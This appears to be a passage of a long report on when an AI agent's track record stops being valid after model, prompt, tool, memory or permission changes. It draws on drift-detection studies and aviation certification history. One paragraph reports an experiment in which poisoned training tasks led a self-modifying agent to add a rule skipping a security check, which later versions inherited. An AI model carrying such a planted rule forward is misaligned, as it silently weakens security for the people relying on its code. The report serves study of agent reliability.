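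Gao and colleagues tried this test on models they had deliberately altered, for example by reducing their numerical precision or training them further. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from that produced by Meta's published weights.

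Continuous monitoring also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a daily test would raise about 18 a year. A threshold of 0.1% would reduce this to about one every three years, but the test would miss more real changes. Repeating the test helps if the change persists. If each test has a 77.4% chance of detecting it, three independent tests would all miss it only about 1% of the time. But some changes are much harder to detect than the median one, and repetition helps less with those.

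Intermittent faults are especially hard to detect. If a routing bug affects 0.8% of requests and the company sends 250 probes, it should expect only two to reach the wrong servers, and those two answers may look normal. Anthropic also found that follow-up requests tended to return to the same faulty server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none, and a monitoring program could have been in the second group.

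### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs report the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces, which makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose that, for one probe, the probability that the answer begins with "hold" rises from 30% to 32%. Using only the answers, a tester would need about 8,400 from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard test of two proportions. A few requests could be enough if the API reports the probabilities, provided the ordinary variation between requests is much smaller than two percentage points.

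Chauvin and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They request one output token at a time and compare the average log probabilities before and after a possible change. Their test could detect a single step of further training, and it cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

This method is becoming harder to use. OpenAI doesn't provide token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) offers an alternative that needs only the text. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable, so a tiny change in the model can change which one it produces. The method works best at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model favour its most likely token. But GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, Anthropic removed the setting from its October 2026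 API version, and Google deprecated it in July. For many of the newest models, customers will have to compare ordinary answers, which takes more samples.

Good records make any of these tests more useful. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends that operators pin the model identifier and log it with every decision, since cloud models may still change without notice. It also suggests replaying recorded cases after each update. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, likewise pairs version pinning with continuous monitoring in *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift*, an entry in its list of threats.

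### What an alarm says about reliability

These tests detect differences, and most differences are harmless. If a model starts writing "Invoice paid" instead of "The invoice has been paid", the test may raise an alarm although every payment is still correct. The most sensitive methods make this problem worse because they can detect a single step of training, which may have no practical effect on how an agent handles invoices. A change may also be an improvement, as OpenAI's image repair was. To find out whether the failure rate has risen, the company has to check the agent's decisions against correct answers.

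Reliability may also have changed even if the monitor detects nothing. An update might affect only a rare kind of document, such as the credit notes in the earlier example. If none of the probes contains one, the company may never see the change, however often it repeats the test. Probes drawn from the company's own work are therefore more useful than general questions, and they should include rare cases where mistakes would be expensive.

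An undetected change can also weaken the evidence from the existing record. If the provider changed something important after the 3,000th invoice, only the last 1,600 payments came from the present system. Those payments alone support a failure rate below about 1 in 350 with 99% confidence, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the full record.

The company could reply that its record already includes the provider's routine maintenance. If the servers changed 20 times during those 4,600 payments and nothing went wrong, that is some evidence that small, familiar changes are usually harmless. But 20 changes are a small sample, and by the rule of three, up to about 15% of such changes could still cause trouble.

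## Which changes to an agent put its record out of date?

A company will usually notice when it replaces its agent's model. It may pay less attention when it rewords the instructions, adds a tool or raises a spending limit, although each of these can change what the agent does. To judge such changes, it helps to know how much an agent's results vary when nothing changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked.

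*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared the effects of swapping an agent's model or scaffold with the variation between reruns of the same agent. It tested seven models in three popular scaffolds on 45 hard programming tasks. Between two runs of an unchanged agent, a median of 13% of tasks switched between pass and fail. Swapping the scaffold also switched 13%, and swapping the model switched 26%. Differences between models were also more consistent across runs. When two models got different results on a task in both of two runs, the same model passed both times in 10 of 15 cases. For pairs of scaffolds, the same scaffold passed both times in 5 of 12 cases, about what chance would produce.

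So a new model puts more of a record in doubt than a new scaffold does, at least on coding tasks. But the test was too coarse to show that an invoice agent's record still holds after a scaffold change. Even with 445 tasks, Liu and Han could reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more. A 5-point rise in the failure rate would be fifty times the rate of 1 in 1,000 that the clean record supports.

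The table is a starting classification of the parts of a configuration, together with the work the agent receives.

| What changes | How the change acts | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Alters reading, judgement and planning together | Evidence about unchanged code and outside checks |
| Reasoning effort and sampling settings | Alters how long the model works on a case and how much its answers vary | The same, plus whatever a comparison on old cases confirms |
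| System prompt | Moves thresholds, such as when to ask for help | Evidence about skills the new wording doesn't touch |
| Tools and their interfaces | Alters what the model reads as well as what it can do | Evidence about decisions that come before the tool call |
| Memory and retrieved documents | Alters the facts available for each case | Evidence on cases that need no stored facts |
| Scaffold | Alters what the model sees, how long it may run and how it recovers from errors | Much of the evidence on short, routine tasks |
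| Permissions | Alters which decisions take effect | Evidence about actions the agent could already take |
| Other agents | Alters the agent's inputs | Evidence on inputs that still look the same |
| Tasks | Alters the operational profile | Evidence for each type of task, weighted by the new mix |

### Scaffold, settings and computing resources

Other researchers report much larger scaffold effects than Liu and Han. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. In *SpatialBench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38%, 48% or 62% of a set of biology data tasks, depending on the scaffold. The results probably differ because of what each study compared. Liu and Han tested three mature products, mostly on the work they were built for, while the 34-point gap is between a scaffold for software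 engineering and a general one. A poor connection between scaffold and tasks can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Mature scaffolds can also suit one model and not another. One of the three, OpenCode, trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with a Qwen model but led one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. A limit on the length of a single response probably caused the deficit. When the model reached this limit, OpenCode didn't ask it to continue, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended that way failed. A scaffold may therefore have a weakness that the old model never exposed because its responses stayed under the limit.

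The effect of a setting can also depend on the scaffold. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. When Liu and Han turned this reasoning off for another Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in one scaffold and rose slightly in the other two. Sampling settings can't make an agent fully repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs even at a temperature of zero.

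Even the computer that runs the agent's tools can affect its performance. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks but different limits on computing resources. Removing the limits raised the score on one benchmark by 6 percentage points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent use methods that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. An agent with a good record on one server may therefore behave differently on a server with fewer resources.

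### Instructions and tools

Rewording a prompt can change how often an agent asks for help. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested agents with open-ended prompts in simulated public services, running each wording ten times. In one scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs. Under two rewordings of the prompt, it did so in 0% and 100% of runs. An agent with a detailed payment policy should be less sensitive to rewording, because open-ended prompts leave the model a lot to decide. But the decision tested is similar to an invoice agent's choice between paying and asking staff.

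*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from a Princeton team, found that many models were still sensitive to paraphrased instructions, though the newest handled them somewhat better. Most models coped well with simulated tool faults and with changes to the names and formats in tool interfaces. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* lists it as a common mistake to treat prompt changes as low-risk because they involve no code.

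Tool descriptions are also text that the model reads, so editing them can change its behaviour even if the tools work exactly as before. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 123 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They had a language model update each server in up to five rounds while keeping its original functions working. The average task score fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4, 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a 10-point scale, updates that added a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points and updates that reworded a tool's description lowered them by 0.81, while removing or replacing tools made little difference.

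In one example, an updated description of a train-ticket search tool mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent followed the hint and searched between two particular stations instead of the two cities, and its score fell from perfect to 5.

Scores also fell, by 4% to 12%, when Liu and colleagues substituted real earlier versions of some servers. This suggests that part of the loss occurs because the tasks were written for one version and fit any other less well. An agent that a company has tuned around its present tools could have the same problem when those tools change.

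Many tool errors are easy to detect. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed fields, left outdated examples in descriptions and added similar-looking tools. Across 500 test cases, these changes made a small Qwen model fail 67 that it had previously passed, mostly because of the added tools. In 65 of the 67, the new call was invalid or incomplete, so ordinary software could have rejected it. If an invoice agent's payment order is rejected, the payment is delayed, but no money is lost as it would be with a valid order for the wrong amount.

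### Permissions, other agents and tasks

A permission determines which of the agent's decisions take effect. Raising a limit may expose the company to mistakes that the old limit blocked, even if the agent's decisions on familiar cases don't change. Removing a human reviewer has the same effect.

Other agents matter because their output is this agent's input. If a separate agent extracts the amounts from scanned invoices and its owner updates it, the payment agent starts to receive different data even though its own configuration hasn't changed. The studies above didn't vary this, so they don't estimate how large the effect is.

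The mix of tasks may matter more than any component of the agent. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success and failure, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Those shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose.

If the company has kept its record by type of invoice, it can adjust for a new mix. Suppose that 4,500 of the clean payments were domestic and 100 were foreign. By the rule of three, the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 1,500 for domestic invoices and 3 in 100 for foreign ones. If foreign invoices grow to a fifth of the work, the combined upper limit is roughly

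0.8 × 0.00067 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.0065,

or about 1 in 150. The agent is the same, but its record now supports a claim about ten times weaker.

### Two accidents with reused software

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

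The Therac-25 could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was dangerous if the target was not in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection, and its manufacturer reused some routines from the older machine. If an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly enough, the software could miss part of the correction and leave the machine in a dangerous state. One Texas clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 before its first accident.

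After the Therac-25 accidents, a user of the Therac-20 found the same fault in its software. On that machine the fault had only blown fuses, because hardware interlocks prevented an overdose. The Therac-20's good safety record therefore reflected its software and interlocks together, and gave little evidence of how the software would behave without them.

Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors played a part. They write that in most computer-related accidents, the requirements overlooked or mishandled some condition in the system or its surroundings. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is an example. Its guidance units used nearly the same design and software as those of Ariane 4, which had flown successfully. Both units failed about 37 seconds after main engine ignition, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

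The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to a routine that aligned the guidance system before launch. The routine served no purpose after liftoff on Ariane 5, but a requirement carried over from Ariane 4 kept it running for about 40 seconds into the flight. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large to convert and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

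The engineers had considered this risk but left that conversion unprotected to save processing time, because the number could not get so large on Ariane 4's flight path. The units' specification didn't include Ariane 5's flight path, and nobody had tested them with a simulation of it. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the problem.

### Memory that outlives the model

When a company replaces an agent's model, the new model usually inherits the old one's notes, saved examples and learned procedures. The updated agent differs from the one that built the record and from a new agent with an empty memory. If the company tests the new model without the inherited memory, it is therefore testing a different system from the one it plans to run.

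Inherited memory often helps. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with another model's notes than with none, though not as well as with their own. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that changing the dataset hurt reused memory more than changing the model did.

In Goyal and Ray's results, swapping notes helped the Llama model and harmed the Qwen model because Qwen's notes were more complete. In their preliminary tests, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence, while Llama's kept only 64.5%. Rebuilding notes from the original history did not always work. Qwen restored at least 90% of normal performance for 34 of 48 histories, but Llama did so for none because it reached its output limit every time before finishing. A company that keeps old correspondence so that a new model can rebuild its notes should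 check in advance that the model can process it.

Updating the search system can damage memory too. Many agents find stored passages with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. Lists from different embedding models are not comparable, even if they have the same length. When Goyal and Ray converted a whole archive to a newer embedding model, accuracy rose by 11.9 points. Converting only half raised it by 5.0 points, and the system gave no error message.

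A stored instruction can also cause bad behavior to persist across versions of an agent. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with an agent that could rewrite its own instructions. Manipulated training tasks led it to add a rule to skip a standard security check on websites. Later versions inherited the rule and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of training on tasks that had not been manipulated.

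An invoice agent might have a note that a supplier often changes its bank details. The note may have made the old model more cautious about such changes, while it leads the new one to accept them without confirmation. A clean record under the old model therefore doesn't show that the notes are safe to use with another model.

### Fingerprinting a configuration

To decide which results still count, the company must know which configuration produced each one. The date of a result isn't enough, because two versions may be running at once. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran old and new versions of its research agent side by side during updates so that work in progress could finish. Under that arrangement, different configurations could pay two invoices in the same minute. Even Liu and Han's controlled study used several releases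 of the Claude Code scaffold, from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280.

A fingerprint solves this with a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if a single character changes. The company can build one in four steps:

1. List every part of the configuration: the model identifier, settings, prompt, tool descriptions as the model sees them, tool and scaffold versions, permissions, and the identifiers of any other agents.
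2. Compute a hash of each part. For prompts that include changing details such as today's date, hash the template instead of the finished text.
3. Hash the whole list to get one code for the configuration.
4. Store that code and the separate hashes with every payment, along with the outcome once somebody has checked it.

Keeping the separate hashes lets the company regroup its evidence later. If it suspects that a payment tool is causing failures, it can count the failures for each version of that tool across all prompts.

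If the fingerprint included the contents of memory, an agent that writes a note after every invoice would get a new fingerprint each time, and the company would have 4,600 records of one payment each. The company can instead fingerprint the rules for writing and searching memory, save regular snapshots of the contents, and log which notes the agent read for each payment. Goyal and Ray also recommend recording which model, prompt and embedding model produced the memory store.

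AWS recommends designating one tested configuration, the last version known to be good, as the baseline. The previous version may not qualify, because it could have been in service for only an hour. A fingerprint can't detect changes inside the provider's systems, so the company still needs the monitoring described earlier.

### Four changes to the invoice agent

If the company installs a new model, the evidence about how the agent reads and judges invoices is out of date. The record for the block on duplicate invoice numbers still applies, though the new model may send it unfamiliar cases. The old invoices remain useful as test cases with known answers.

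Next, suppose the company keeps the model but changes one line of the prompt from "pass an invoice to staff if anything is unclear" to "pass an invoice to staff only when necessary." The agent probably reads amounts as well as before, but it may now pay invoices it used to hold. Suppose it previously paid 4,600 invoices and held 400, and would now pay half of those 400. If 5% of those 200 payments were wrong, there would be 10 wrong payments in 4,800, or about 1 in 480. The company needs to replay the 400 held invoices to find these errors, because replaying the 4,600 paid ones would not reveal them.

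A new payment tool mostly affects the last step, so the evidence about reading and matching invoices is still useful. But the tool's description is new text for the model, and the company should confirm that the agent's decisions haven't changed. It can run both tools in a test environment and compare the payment orders field by field. Software will catch a missing account number but may miss an amount in pounds sent to a tool that expects pence, because the order's format is still valid. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest removing the old tool instead of leaving both available.

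Finally, suppose the company changes only the agent's payment limit, raising it from £5,000 to £50,000. The record for invoices below £5,000 may be unaffected, but the agent has no record for invoices between £5,000 and £50,000 because it has never paid one. Larger invoices may also come from different suppliers, follow different approval rules and attract more fraud.

The old limit may also have hidden mistakes on small invoices, as the interlocks did on the Therac-20. If the agent misread £450.00 as £45,000, the old limit would have blocked the payment, but the new one would let it through. Before raising the limit, the company should search its logs for payments that the limit stopped. If a misreading caused any of them, the record was never clean, and those failures should be added to it.

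### Can small changes be waved through?

Requalifying an agent after every minor edit would be expensive, and many edits are harmless. In one of Liu and Han's checks, a year-old release of Claude Code and the current one solved the same number of hard tasks, to within one. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code scaffold with a fixed model, running each release twice on 50 programming tasks. Success rates ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend across releases. Based on how often repeated runs disagreed, chance alone would produce a range of about 10 percentage points, so some releases probably were better than others.

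The agent's average token use rose by more than 70% between the first nine releases and the latest ones. In one case it rose by 52% between two releases a day apart, with no change in the success rate. All the changes that Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced had passed the project's automated checks. They add that most scaffolds of this kind update themselves or press users to update, so a company may accept such changes without deciding to.

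The combined effect of many small changes depends on whether they push in the same direction. If a company makes 24 changes a year and each raises the failure rate by 10%, a rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes almost 1 in 100. If each change is equally likely to raise or lower the rate by about that much, most of the effects cancel, and the rate would typically rise or fall by a factor of about 1.6 over the year. The Qwen Code results look more like the second case for success and the first for cost. But a company that repeatedly edits its agent to be faster, or to ask staff fewer questions, is pushing in one direction and is likely to make the agent less cautious.

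Comparing each version only with the one before makes a steady decline hard to see. Suppose four changes each lower the success rate by 2 percentage points. On a test like Liu and Han's, which has 445 tasks, the company has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting each drop. If it compares the agent after all four changes with the original, it will almost certainly detect the combined drop of 8 points.

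A company can reasonably let some changes through with a brief check, such as a corrected spelling in a log message that the model never reads. But small changes can also be risky, and the riskiest of the four above may be the single digit added to the payment limit. It is safer to judge a change by whether it affects what the model reads, which actions it can take, or which mistakes other safeguards will stop. The company should count the changes of this kind made since the last full test, and decide in advance how many it will accept before testing the agent against the baseline again.

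## How does aviation decide what must be certified again?

Manufacturers keep airliner designs in production for decades and change them throughout. Re-examining the whole aircraft after every change would be impractical, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, require the manufacturer to work out what each change affects. The manufacturer must show again that those areas meet the safety requirements, but may rely on earlier evidence for the rest.

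### Minor, major, significant and substantial changes

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft's design. Under the US rule in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* (14 CFR 21.93), a change to a certified design is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on the aircraft's weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics, or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A manufacturer may approve a minor change, using a method the FAA accepts, before submitting any supporting data. For a major change, the manufacturer must submit data and show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules.

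Because reliability is on the list, even a small change counts as minor only if the manufacturer has grounds for believing that reliability will stay the same. Nobody has such grounds for a new language model before testing it.

A second rule, 14 CFR 21.101, decides which edition of the safety requirements a changed aircraft must meet. Engineers call it the changed product rule. The requirements that apply to a design, each in a particular edition, are its certification basis. By default, a change and the areas it affects must meet the requirements in force on the day the manufacturer applies. The manufacturer may use an older edition in three cases:

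- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The FAA finds that the change doesn't affect the area in question.
- The change does affect the area, but meeting the newer requirement would add little safety or would be impractical.

The older edition can't predate the one in the aircraft's existing certificate. Some light aircraft have a broader exception, and the FAA can impose special conditions on novel features that existing requirements don't cover well.

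A manufacturer that may use the older requirements still cannot reuse all of its older test results. Even if a major change is not significant, the manufacturer must show that the changed and affected areas comply with whichever edition of the requirements applies. Only unaffected areas keep their earlier findings without new work.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) gives the example of pressurising an unpressurised cabin. The most extensive changes are "substantial" and require a new type certificate. The FAA considers a change substantial when most of the existing evidence no longer applies, so the manufacturer can't argue from the new design's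 similarity to the old one.

The FAA adopted the rule in 2000 because manufacturers kept amending old certificates. FAA officials observed that each product in such a series might differ little from the one before it, but the last could differ greatly from the first. A manufacturer must therefore add up related changes. If it proposes a 5% weight increase after earlier increases of 4% and 3% for which the certification basis was not updated, it must treat the proposal as an increase of about 12%. This is the same precaution as comparing an edited agent with its original baseline instead of with last month's version.

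An area of an aircraft can need new evidence even if nobody has changed it. The FAA gives the example of adding a fuel tank. The old tanks are physically the same, but fuel now moves between tanks differently and the gauges must account for the new tank, so the whole fuel system may count as affected.

Europe's rules use nearly the same categories, and the FAA harmonised its guidance with the authorities in Europe, Canada and Brazil. In Europe, though, a minor change must also have no appreciable effect on operational suitability data, which include the minimum training for pilots, and a company that EASA has approved as a design organisation can classify changes and approve minor ones under that approval. Europe has also moved faster on information security. The trade association AIA (2022) described published European rules at a time when the FAA was still using special conditions to the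 same effect.

### Changed software

For software, both regulators accept an industry standard called DO-178C. Developers who follow it link each requirement for the system to more detailed software requirements, to the code that implements them and to the tests that check them. An engineer can follow these links from a requirement to its code, or from code back to the requirement it implements.

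The amount of work depends on the worst thing that could happen if the software failed:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to satisfy | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in a decision, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, in both directions |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
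| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Developers can't show by testing that a program causes fewer than one catastrophe in a billion flight hours, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave. DO-178C requires more disciplined development as the consequences of a failure get worse, but it doesn't assign a failure rate to any level. A developer who satisfies all 71 objectives has good reasons to trust the program but no measured probability of failure on demand (pfd).

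Advisory Circular 20-115D, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), explains how to reuse software approved under earlier editions of the standard. The developer first reviews how the software has performed in service. If it has caused safety problems or has open problem reports that matter for the new installation, the developer must plan how to resolve them. The developer then checks that the original software level is high enough for the new use. Software approved for a use where failure would be a nuisance can't be reused where failure could bring down the aircraft, however well it has worked.

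If the software passes both checks and needs no modification, the original approval may stand. If it needs modification, the developer does a change impact analysis, a documented study of what the change can affect and what must be tested again.

A good service record has a limited role in this process. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), an order whose chapters on changed software the agency has since replaced, unaffected parts kept their approval. Relevant, trouble-free service counted as further reassurance about errors still hidden in those parts, but not about the changed parts. The approval also didn't automatically cover a very different use. In the order's example, an air data computer used in piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet is installed in a business jet flying at 50,000 feet. The developer would have to assess the software again, even though it is identical.

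### A small change, step by step

Suppose an autopilot holds an aircraft at a chosen altitude, and a number called the gain sets how strongly it reacts when the aircraft drifts. Engineers want to raise the gain from 1.0 to 1.2 because pilots find the correction sluggish. The original tests covered gains from 0.8 to 1.5. The FAA's order and the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) suggest roughly the following steps:

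1. The engineers identify the approved version they are starting from, and list the problem reports that the change should resolve.
2. They trace the gain to the requirements it serves, such as how fast the aircraft must return to its altitude and how far it may overshoot. From there they find the code and the tests.
3. They follow the data to find every other component that uses the autopilot's output. They also check memory, timing and the barriers that stop a fault in one program from disturbing another. The order treats a remaining timing margin below 10%, or a memory margin below 5%, as a possible safety concern.
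4. They check the development tools. A new compiler can alter machine code throughout the program even if the engineers edited only one number.
5. They classify the change. The order lists a new gain within the originally tested range as a possible minor change, as long as the system is used as before and has had no trouble in service. A gain of 1.8 would fall outside that range.
6. They rerun the tests for altitude holding and for anything else the analysis identified, and write new tests if the old ones were inadequate.
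7. They record the analysis and the results. The FAA, or a person it has authorised, must agree with a "minor" classification before the equipment goes on an aircraft in service.

The order rules out classifying a change by counting lines of code. The single digit added to the invoice agent's payment limit shows why.

The analysis depends on how accurately engineers judge the severity of a failure. If they underestimate it, every later step will be less rigorous than it should be.

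### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in June 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a change to the existing 737, and the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. Some of the requirements it had to meet dated from 1967, when the FAA certified the first 737, and others came from later years, up to the time of the application.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

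Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. Indonesian accident investigators reported in 2019 that the limit on a single MCAS command rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote in a covering letter to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that MCAS had changed from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. He asked whether poor communication had kept people from examining the consequences.

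A Lion Air MAX crashed after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In each, a faulty reading from one angle-of-attack sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor first among the aircraft's safety issues, and the repeated commands second.

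The design depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unintended MCAS activation and counter it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated such an activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the sensor failure that might cause this movement, or the other warnings that failure would set off. The crews in both accidents faced several alarms at once. If Boeing had rated an unintended activation as catastrophic, the safety rules would not have allowed a single faulty sensor to cause it.

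The Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for self-contained changes. But the process did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors. Reuters quoted its finding that MCAS was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. The panel recommended examining every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crews.

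Under the existing rule, a change is significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the earlier certification, but this helps only if somebody checks those assumptions. The older 737's long service record could not replace that check, because the older aircraft did not have MCAS.

Missing information was also a cause. FAA staff knew too little about how MCAS worked to assess Boeing's certification plans properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reported evidence of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who had authority to approve designs on the FAA's behalf. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A stricter test for significant changes would not have solved this problem, since the FAA can't classify a change correctly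 if the applicant conceals what the change does.

### What regulators have changed since

The MAX returned to service after 20 months. Its revised software compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, activates MCAS only once each time the angle becomes too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to override MCAS.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. According to the FAA, this includes safety assessments of systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The act also tightened supervision of company employees who approve designs on the agency's behalf and required a review of the changed product rule.

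That review has been slow. An international group of authorities published proposals in September 2022, and the FAA set up an advisory committee in April 2024. The committee had made 14 recommendations when the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) extended its work to July 2026. The committee's tasks included clearer criteria for substantial changes and guidance on judging a change's effect on the whole aircraft. Its addendum from that July (Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, 2026) recommends updating the FAA's published examples of each category of change. In August 2026, seven years after the joint review, the rule still had the tests for significant changes and unaffected areas that applied to the MAX.

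The FAA is also under pressure to work faster. In June 2026, it proposed to modernise its requirements for airliners and align some of them with Europe's (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*). The FAA (2026) expects the proposal to cut the time and cost of certifying new and changed products while maintaining or improving safety. In October, the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for faster certification, citing long approval times and foreign competition.

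### Why the method doesn't fit a neural network

In a change impact analysis, engineers must be able to show that some part of a program is unaffected. The engineers who changed the autopilot's gain could trace it to two requirements, a section of code and a set of tests. But nobody can trace the requirement "hold an invoice if the bank details have changed" to particular weights in a language model. Many behaviours share the same weights, and further training can change most of them at once.

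If a provider trains a model to read credit notes better, the analysis therefore cannot establish that the model's handling of foreign currencies is unaffected, so it would have to mark the whole model as affected. Sheng and Lu found regressions in every comparison they made, which suggests that this caution is reasonable.

A gain and a language model weight are both numbers in a file, but the gain has a known purpose and a range of values that engineers have tested. A language model has billions of weights, and no individual weight has a tested range.

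The coverage targets in DO-178C are also much less informative for a neural network. In ordinary software, a test that reaches a new branch checks a new case. A network performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications for every input, so a few tests can run almost all its code while revealing little about how it handles other inputs.

Aviation's method still works for the ordinary software around the model, such as the invoice agent's block on duplicate invoice numbers. But engineers also need to check what a new model sends to that software, for the same reason that the FAA re-examines old fuel tanks. If the new model writes "INV-0042" where the old one wrote "42", the unchanged block may miss a duplicate.

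### Guidance on learned components

Regulators have so far focused on models that stop learning before they enter service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, and excludes those that adapt in use. In November 2025, EASA followed the paper with a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07.

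A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has taken a similar course. Its draft standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, starts with models trained offline on labelled examples. Under this approach, a retrained model would be a design change, which the manufacturer would have to justify under the existing rules before installing the model.

EASA proposes "learning assurance" in place of tracing each requirement to its code. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, controls the training process, and verifies the finished model against its requirements. After retraining, the developer could reuse the definition of those conditions and perhaps much of the data, but would have to test the model again.

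A company that rents a language model usually can't do even this much, because it doesn't have the provider's training data or records. It can apply change impact analysis to its own scaffold, tools and permissions, but it has to test a new model as a whole on its own invoices.

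## How do nuclear power and railways classify changes?

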